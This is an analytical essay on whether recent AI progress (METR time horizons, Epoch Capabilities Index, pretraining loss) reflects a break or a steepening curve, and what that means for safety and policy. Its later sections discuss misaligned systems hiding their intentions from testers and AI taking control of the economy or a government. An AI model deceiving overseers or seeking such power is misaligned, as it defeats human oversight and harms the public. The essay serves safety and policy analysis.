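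They also estimate how strong the feedback is now, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI systems' results on many tests into one score. Raising the score by one point takes about 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency, and in their calibration, 15 percent more research effort produces 15 percent more efficiency. Progress would therefore accelerate without more people or computing power if each extra point made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made research about 9 percent more productive since coding agents arrived, and that this figure is rising. If it rose smoothly past 15 percent, progress with a fixed number of people and chips would go from slowing down slightly to speeding up slightly, without a jump.

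## Whether recent AI progress shows a break or a steepening curve

If AI already speeds up AI research, the effect should eventually appear in measures of AI progress. Three measures go back far enough to check: METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index and pretraining loss. Progress on all three has sped up since 2023, though at different times. Each speedup could be a sudden jump in level, a sudden increase in rate, or part of a single accelerating curve.

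### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon measures an AI system's ability in human working time. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Each AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve relating the system's chance of success to how long the task takes humans. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

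A system with a two-hour horizon may always complete some two-hour tasks and always fail others, rather than succeeding half the time at each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. GPT-5 always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed another third.

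In March 2025, METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Growth has been faster in recent years, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) measures the increase on both the original tasks and a larger set.

| Models released | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, new 228 tasks |
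|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (older models keep their original estimates) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Doubling times shorten towards the present in both columns. A continuously steepening curve would produce this pattern, but so would a single speed-up in 2024.

The new tasks also changed the apparent pace of progress. The measured horizon of GPT-4's first version fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. The ratio between the same two models' horizons therefore rose from 26 to 61.

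Measuring AI progress by task length may also create some of the acceleration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes in length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed most of this easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so their horizons could grow quickly without an equally large gain in ability.

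This can't explain all of the speedup, because horizons have kept growing quickly beyond 30 minutes. On the new tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 320 minutes nine months later. At that rate, horizons double about every 3.7 months, though this estimate uses only two models.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much uncertainty about the human working times affects METR's estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. One untested possibility is that METR gave the hardest tasks to the most skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short and could distort the doubling time too.

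The more immediate problem is that METR is running out of hard tasks. Since May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. If the horizon had kept doubling every 89 days after Claude Opus 4.5, it would have passed 16 hours in April 2026, about when the measure stopped being reliable.

### One score from many tests

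The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts AI systems that took different tests on a common scale. It uses a statistical model of this form:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−k·(A − D)))

Here A is the system's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and k is how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. A system whose ability equals the difficulty should get half the marks. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the known scores, then scales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

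Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight possible trends on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. The trends include a straight line, two straight lines, an exponential and a hyperbola. Epoch AI fitted each one to the data up to a given date, checked how well it predicted the following six months, and repeated this with later dates.

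Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures. The best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and another to all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. That would be a step in both the level and the rate of progress, beginning in 2024. However, several smooth accelerating curves predicted each measure nearly as well.

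Epoch AI's split avoids picking a break date, but it isn't neutral, because reasoning models were already known to have done well by 2026. Developers had also changed several things within a few months, including how much computing power models used to answer and how much reinforcement learning (RL) they received. RL rewards a model for successful answers, so it works best where a computer can check them, as in mathematics and programming. These subjects dominate the three measures that sped up. WeirdML, which has received less attention in RL training and allows only five attempts at each problem, showed no speedup. Progress in work that is harder to check may not have accelerated as much.

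The record ECI score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is about 15 points a year. The uncertainty range for a single recent model can span about six points, or nearly five months of progress at that pace, which is too wide to date a break precisely.

The record also combines companies that may have sped up at different times. According to a recent addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) on LessWrong, OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's changed little until late 2025 and then roughly doubled too. Since each company led the field after its own speedup, the record sped up only about twofold overall. On this reading, Anthropic may simply have started benefiting from large-scale RL a year later than OpenAI.

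METR attributes more of Anthropic's later speedup to help from AI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR reviewed the company's internal evidence from August to October 2026. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR estimated that AI's help might account for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about this.

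The shape of Anthropic's speedup is just as uncertain. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart without the smaller Sonnet models in *dprkay's Shortform*. The remaining data also fit well with a jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had argued against a jump alone as the explanation, but a jump could still account for some of the apparent speedup.

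### How well base models predict text

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then to hold a conversation or solve problems. The first stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. The model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To calculate a model's loss, one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averages the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). For example, if a model gave the three correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, its loss is (0.11 + 0.51 + 1.20)/3, or 0.61. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity.

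In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). He argues that a model gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict a huge body of text, and that other techniques then harness it. He therefore thinks companies should compare their losses and use them in shared safety standards. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training.

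In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that the models gave to the correct token rose by about 2 percent a year before the break and 17 percent a year after it. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power and data used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

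The ratio of seven is uncertain because it depends heavily on the earlier slope, which is close to zero. With the later slope unchanged, an earlier slope of 0.039 a year would make the ratio four, and one of 0.016 would make it ten. METR now gives a range of about four to ten, depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

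Some of the flatness before 2026 might come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and may not have corrected for this. If the new tokens were longer, each would be harder to predict, and the change would have hidden some progress. The sample of code is also small, and Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact. The post expresses doubt about this but doesn't rule it out.

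A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI was widely known to have struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then use the computing power it had accumulated to train larger models quickly. gw considers this the default explanation, against which any other should be judged.

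The record fits this account fairly well. Don't Worry About the Vase finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5 in 2026. By the fitted lines, loss fell by roughly 0.07 from late 2022 to February 2026 and by another 0.12 by November. Spread evenly over those four years, the improvement would have been about 0.05 a year. If OpenAI could have kept up that pace, 2026 would be a late return to trend, which AI Impacts' method wouldn't count as a discontinuity.

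If catching up fully explains the fast decline in loss, the decline should end soon. It hadn't clearly ended by November, since OpenAI's next internal model, which Cotra and Denain left out of their fit, had an even lower loss. Pachocki also thinks a burst of advances in training methods, partly due to AI, could come as early as 2027.

In December, Anthropic published its own loss curve in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies use different test data, so one can compare the shapes of their curves but not the losses themselves. The comparison somewhat supports gw's explanation, but it also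 suggests that something sped up at both companies.

### When a break in one measure is missing from another

A break in pretraining loss need not mean a break in AI capability. Techkoll reports that METR sees no corresponding change in 2026 in the ECI or in METR's own Capability Index. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses the METR index. The reverse happened in the 2024 speedup, when test scores rose faster but OpenAI's loss hardly moved.

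Reinforcement learning explains much of the mismatch between loss and capability, because it comes after pretraining and so doesn't affect the base model's loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use longer answers. A model that gets better at this can score higher on tests with hardly any change in its loss.

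Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* studies models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same base-model loss, ECI scores still rose 52 percent as fast as the best scores for such models overall, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. So roughly half of their progress came from something that loss doesn't measure. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

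A break in loss therefore can't confirm a break in test scores, or vice versa. The 2026 change in OpenAI's loss looks like a step change in the rate of one contributor to capability, at one company, possibly after a long delay. It is much weaker evidence of a new growth mode for AI as a whole.

### Two straight lines or one curve

A smooth curve can produce a large difference between two fitted slopes, so such a difference doesn't show a break in the trend. For example, if progress follows y = t² starting at t = 0, the best-fitting pair of joined straight lines meets at the halfway point, and the second line is exactly three times as steep as the first. A more sharply accelerating curve would give a larger ratio.

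Distinguishing a break from a smooth curve requires looking at the data on each side of the supposed break. If the pace changed once, the points on each side should scatter evenly around a straight line. If progress accelerated smoothly, they should curve upward, with the middle points below the line and the end points above it. OpenAI's 13 models are too few to show this pattern reliably, especially since fitting two joined lines already requires estimating four numbers (a starting level, two slopes and a break date).

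Choosing the break date from the data adds to the problem, because trying every possible date and keeping the best one will usually produce a better fit than a single line, even in data with no break. A fair test has to correct for that search or fix the date beforehand on other grounds, such as the release of the first reasoning model. Epoch AI's method of predicting later data is a better safeguard, because a curve that only fits noise tends to predict badly.

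ECI points have no natural size, so a different but equally reasonable scale could turn a straight trend into a gently accelerating one. A smooth change of scale can't put a sharp corner in a smooth curve, so a clear corner would be stronger evidence than a gentle bend. Identifying a corner would require many closely spaced models. When models come out months apart, even a smooth change can look like a corner, as the easy stretch in METR's tasks shows.

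### How long the answer could take

Three hypothetical AI systems show why a year or two of data may not be enough to tell a break from a steepening curve. All three horizons start at the same length and take four months to double the first time. The first keeps doubling every four months. The second switches after month 6 to doubling every 3.2 months. For the third, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, which is hyperbolic growth with b of about 0.15.

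| Month | Doubles every 4 months | Changes pace at month 6 | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.8-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 12 | 8-fold | 10.4-fold | 10.4-fold |
| 18 | 23-fold | 38-fold | 51-fold |
| 24 | 64-fold | 140-fold | 415-fold |
| 36 | 512-fold | 1,900-fold | 3.8 million-fold |

The third horizon becomes infinite at month 40, because its infinitely many doublings take a total of 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. Unlike infinite world output, an infinite time horizon isn't physically impossible, since it would mean only that the system succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length.

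After a year, however, the third horizon is only about 30 percent longer than the first and about the same as the second. METR's 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, roughly a factor of two either way, so a single measurement couldn't tell the three apart. By month 18 the third horizon is more than twice the first, and by about month 22 it is twice the second.

Fitting a trend to several models helps, but the estimated doubling time is still uncertain. For models since 2023, METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days, with a 95 percent interval of 107 to 161 days, or about 20 percent either way. In the example, at the end of the first year, the second horizon doubles every 3.2 months and the third takes 2.8 months to double, a difference too small to detect with an interval that wide. A year later, the third takes 1.6 months, half as long as the second, so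 the two should be easy to tell apart.

Researchers would need a measure that still works then. If all three horizons started at one hour and METR's tasks were reliable only up to 16 hours, the first horizon would reach that limit in month 16 and the other two in month 14, before the measurements could separate them. METR would therefore need many more tasks that take people weeks or months. It would also have to test older models on those tasks, or a change of tasks could again be mistaken for a change in the pace of progress.

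If the rate of AI progress rose in a single step, doubling times on the same tasks should stay near their new value through several more doublings. If progress follows a hyperbolic curve, they should keep getting shorter, by a similar proportion each time. A new training method such as RL could raise the pace once, while AI that speeds up its own development could keep raising it. Records of how much research AI does would therefore help show which pattern to expect.

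## What goes wrong when the two ideas are confused

Researchers may need years of data to tell a step from a steepening curve, but people already draw invalid conclusions from whichever one they expect. Some infer from the absence of a step that there will be plenty of time, or from a short takeoff that there will be no warning. Others infer that AI is less dangerous than they had thought because the old argument for a sudden takeoff failed.

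### "No jump, so plenty of time"

Suppose AI capability doubles in eight months, then in six, with each later doubling also taking three-quarters as long as the one before. This curve has no step. A government becomes alarmed in month 14, when capability has quadrupled, and takes 18 months to pass a law and set up a regulator. The regulator opens in month 32, when the formula reaches infinity. By month 26, capability is about 14 times what it was when the government became alarmed.

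Christiano's gradual scenario may not leave much more time than a sudden jump would. People often describe it as the industrial revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. A commenter on *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* says the industrial revolution took about 150 years, so the AI version would take between 1.5 and 15 years. Another commenter thinks Christiano had five to ten years in mind. Governments could negotiate a treaty in 15 years but probably not in 1.5. They can't work out which to plan for just from knowing that progress will be continuous.

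### "Very fast, so no warning"

A fast takeoff can give a lot of warning if weaker systems show the same problems before stronger ones do. Suppose AI goes from today's level to far beyond human ability in two years, through 12 new systems, each 1.5 times as capable as the last. The final system is about 130 times as capable as today's. If it can deceive the people testing it, some earlier system has probably tried to do so and failed. If capability instead stayed flat for ten years and then rose 130-fold overnight, people would have five times as long to prepare but no such failures to learn from.

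*Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* gives a real example of fast progress without a leap. Image generators called generative adversarial networks (GANs) improved very quickly, but no project jumped far ahead. Each paper improved slightly on the last and used more computing power.

The same post predicts that some AI systems will turn against their developers and fail before any system succeeds, which would let developers fix the problem in later systems. Commenters doubt this would be enough, because a system too weak to win could hide its intentions, as Yudkowsky also warned, and wait while developers built more systems like it.

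Even a clear warning might not change what companies do. Misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with what people want, would still mostly follow instructions while it was too weak to take over. Each company could therefore earn a lot by using more of it while adding only a little to the overall risk. Together, the companies could give such systems enough power that people could no longer stop them.

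### "The old argument failed, so the danger has gone"

AI could be dangerous without a sudden takeoff. Suppose AI systems make 1 percent of the important decisions in business and government, and their share doubles every year. After six years they make 64 percent. There are thousands of these systems, none far ahead of the others, and each optimizes for something measurable, such as sales or test scores, that only roughly matches what people want. People could lose control of the economy this way without a sudden jump in any single system's ability.

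This is close to how the philosopher William MacAskill described Christiano's picture of an AI catastrophe in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that MacAskill co-founded (Wiblin and Harris, 2020, *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*). In the older case for AI risk, from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, a single system rapidly became superintelligent and took control. MacAskill said that many people working on AI safety now had quite different reasons for worrying, and he found it strange that the arguments had shifted while the conclusion stayed the same.

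MacAskill had placed a lot of weight on the older argument. If it failed, he wanted someone to publish a thorough new case, because he thought such a big claim needed more than a couple of blog posts from one person. Without such a case, AI might only be as important as electricity or steel, rather than a threat to humanity's survival.

Martin replied in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* that the basic assumptions still held and that people had only become less confident of a step change. On Martin's reading, the older argument holds that an AI system above human level in every relevant ability would be sufficient for very rapid growth, because it could improve itself. Christiano can accept this and still expect a gradual start. Even on this view, such a system would improve itself explosively if someone put it in a world with no other AI. Martin adds the orthogonality thesis, the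 claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and concludes that the old reasons for working on AI safety still apply.

Martin is right about speed, since expecting smooth progress before human-level AI is no reason to expect slow progress afterwards.

However, MacAskill was already fairly open to what Martin calls a discontinuity. In the same interview he called the argument that AI could bring a new growth mode "pretty good", with some caveats. His doubts were mostly about the older account of how AI would go wrong, which he thought fitted modern AI poorly. In that account, people give a command to an already powerful system, which carries it out literally and disastrously. Developers now start with a weak system and train it step by step, so they can watch how it behaves and start again if it goes wrong. Modern systems are also fairly good at picking up concepts that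 nobody can define exactly.

Martin's reply doesn't answer this objection. The orthogonality thesis is that an intelligent system could have bad goals, not that training is likely to produce them. MacAskill mentioned a newer argument that training might do so, from researchers at MIRI. They worried that a system trained to earn a reward could end up with other goals, much as evolution selected people for having children without making most of them try to have as many as possible. That argument doesn't depend on a step, but it needs its own evidence. So MacAskill was right that part of the case had changed, though the change gave no reason to expect slow progress, as Martin said.

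MacAskill later changed his mind about speed. In another interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he took the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years quite seriously, and that of an intelligence explosion soon afterwards much more seriously than before. He cited recent progress in AI as one reason.

### What researchers and governments need to know

Whether there will be a step matters most for choosing safety methods. In one approach, each AI system supervises a slightly more capable successor. Suppose a supervisor can reliably check a system up to twice as capable as itself. Ten successive systems, each one and a half times as capable as the last, would take AI to about 58 times its starting level, with every system under reliable supervision. If capability jumped 58-fold at once, the supervisor could not reliably check the new system.

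Martin thinks a large step would rule out such gradual methods, so developers would need an ambitious method that gave an AI system the right values on the first attempt. *takes on takeoff* adds that a step could create a false sense of security, because methods that had worked well until then might suddenly stop working.

The difference between a steep rise and a step matters for AI safety methods, even though the two can look alike. *Continuity Assumptions* argues that many views about which methods can work depend on whether people expect true discontinuities or only steep rises. During a steep rise there are still intermediate systems to study, provided that someone builds them and has time to test them.

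Martin still considers how long progress takes more important than whether it is continuous. He says steps matter because they imply a much shorter takeoff and because large ones would defeat gradual methods. The first reason doesn't always hold, since a step that only raised economic growth from 3 to 6 percent could leave decades to respond.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with Martin in the comments on *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*. Shah argued that steps determine which research programmes will work, and that the amount of time has very little influence on this. He allowed that time might matter more for strategy and policy, though he hadn't thought much about it. He guessed that steps would be key there too, because they affect what kinds of institutions people should build.

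Shah's view seems right for choosing a method, but time also affects whether people can use the method. If the ten systems in the example appeared over ten years, researchers would have a year to examine each one, but if they appeared over ten weeks, researchers would have only a week, and the method would work only if AI did nearly all the checking. A research group choosing between gradual supervision and a method that must work the first time should ask how large the steps between systems will be, then consider how much time it will have for each system when deciding how much of the work to automate.

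Time matters more directly for policy, because legislatures and treaty negotiations can't speed up much. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* similarly distinguishes a fast takeoff, which gives society too little time to respond and coordinate, from a discontinuous one, in which AI capability could suddenly outrun existing safety measures and governance. A government could address the first danger by preparing emergency powers, and the second by requiring larger safety margins than current systems seem to need.

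A commenter on *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* suggests a measure designed for policy, which is the time from when AI is capable enough for senior officials to realise what is coming until a group of AI systems could take over the world if they tried. Governments would be most likely to take unprecedented action in that period. Its length depends partly on the officials, since a government that pays attention earlier has longer to act, even if AI progresses at the same rate.

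### Jumps that only outsiders see

Progress that is smooth for an AI company can look like a jump to everyone else. In a comment on *Modelling Continuous Progress*, Martin uses the term "practical discontinuity" for cases where a single project seems to the outside world to explode out of nowhere. He thinks a step change in AI's ability to improve itself would produce one, but sufficiently steep continuous growth could too.

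One cause is a lead over rivals. If two companies follow the same path six months apart, the gap in their capabilities depends on how fast capability is doubling. The last column of the table shows how far ahead in time the leader is if it stays 1.4 times as capable as its rival.

| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a six-month lead | Lead in time from a 1.4-fold advantage |
|---|---|---|
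| Year | 1.4-fold | 6 months |
| 6 months | 2-fold | 3 months |
| 3 months | 4-fold | 6 weeks |
| Month | 64-fold | 2 weeks |

Companies can also keep their best systems to themselves. If a company's capability doubles every two months but it releases a system only once a year, the public sees a 64-fold jump at each release, while the company's staff see six doublings. Another commenter on Martin's original post notes that programmers might use a promising new system on AI research before anything else, because they already know the field and can start without designing or marketing a product.

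Slow adoption can also hide progress, when companies take years to use available systems and then catch up quickly. In that case anyone who tests the systems, including a regulator, can see the change coming. But outsiders can't test an unreleased system unless its developer lets them. *AI 2040*, a policy plan by Kokotajlo and several co-authors that Lawfare discusses with him, might help. It calls for the United States and China to be extremely open about their AI research, to prevent a race between them. That openness would also give each country a better view of the other's progress.

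### Taking over without a step

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that even in a gradual takeoff, one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to take over the world. His later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* starts with an improved version of this argument before correcting it. Since the industrial revolution, a 30-year lead would probably have been enough for one country to dominate the rest. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Companies fairly often have leads of that length today, and one that kept its ideas secret might keep its lead for a few years.

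Kokotajlo then found that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the world produces 100 ideas a year and a company has 300 secret ones, which puts it three years ahead. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the world produces 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas give the company a lead of less than four months. A decisive lead shrinks from 30 years to three, but it is still 3,000 ideas. The company would still need ten times as many secret ideas, so faster progress alone has brought it no closer to a decisive advantage.

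Whether the store grows depends on where the speedup comes from. Kokotajlo compares two projects to identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. If each accelerates under its own power, the distance between them grows but the time gap stays at three seconds. If a strong wind provides 90 percent of both cars' acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the time gap shrinks greatly. The wind stands for public research that every project can use. In the table above, projects that improve themselves in secret would follow the middle column, while projects that rely mostly on shared research would be closer to the last column.

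Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong and a decisive advantage becomes less likely the more widely a takeoff is spread. But he still thought a single company could gain one, and that doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough.

A company that keeps its ideas secret by not selling its technology has less money for computing power and staff, so rivals that do sell theirs may overtake it. Spies and departing employees can also carry its ideas out. A commenter replies that leaks and spying depend on people and may not speed up as much as AI research, in which case building a lead would be easier than in the past. Kokotajlo agrees that this would help the leader but isn't sure it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead.

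Christiano accepted that a major country might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but thought this much less plausible for a company. Kokotajlo answered that a company could gain control of a government without fighting it, through AI-enhanced lobbying and activism, along with "some skullduggery". He said he usually imagines that AI systems have taken over the company by then.

Nuclear weapons make conquest harder even for a country with a large lead. Luisa Rodriguez, summarising an interview on AI and nuclear deterrence, reports the view that AI could improve a country's ability to destroy its rival's weapons but could hardly make success certain, because nobody can test a first strike on the actual target. A strike that destroyed 95 percent of a rival's 1,000 warheads would leave it with 50. This is a strong objection to conquest by force, but a weaker one to Kokotajlo's scenario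 of a company taking control of a government, because the company would gain control of the government's weapons too.
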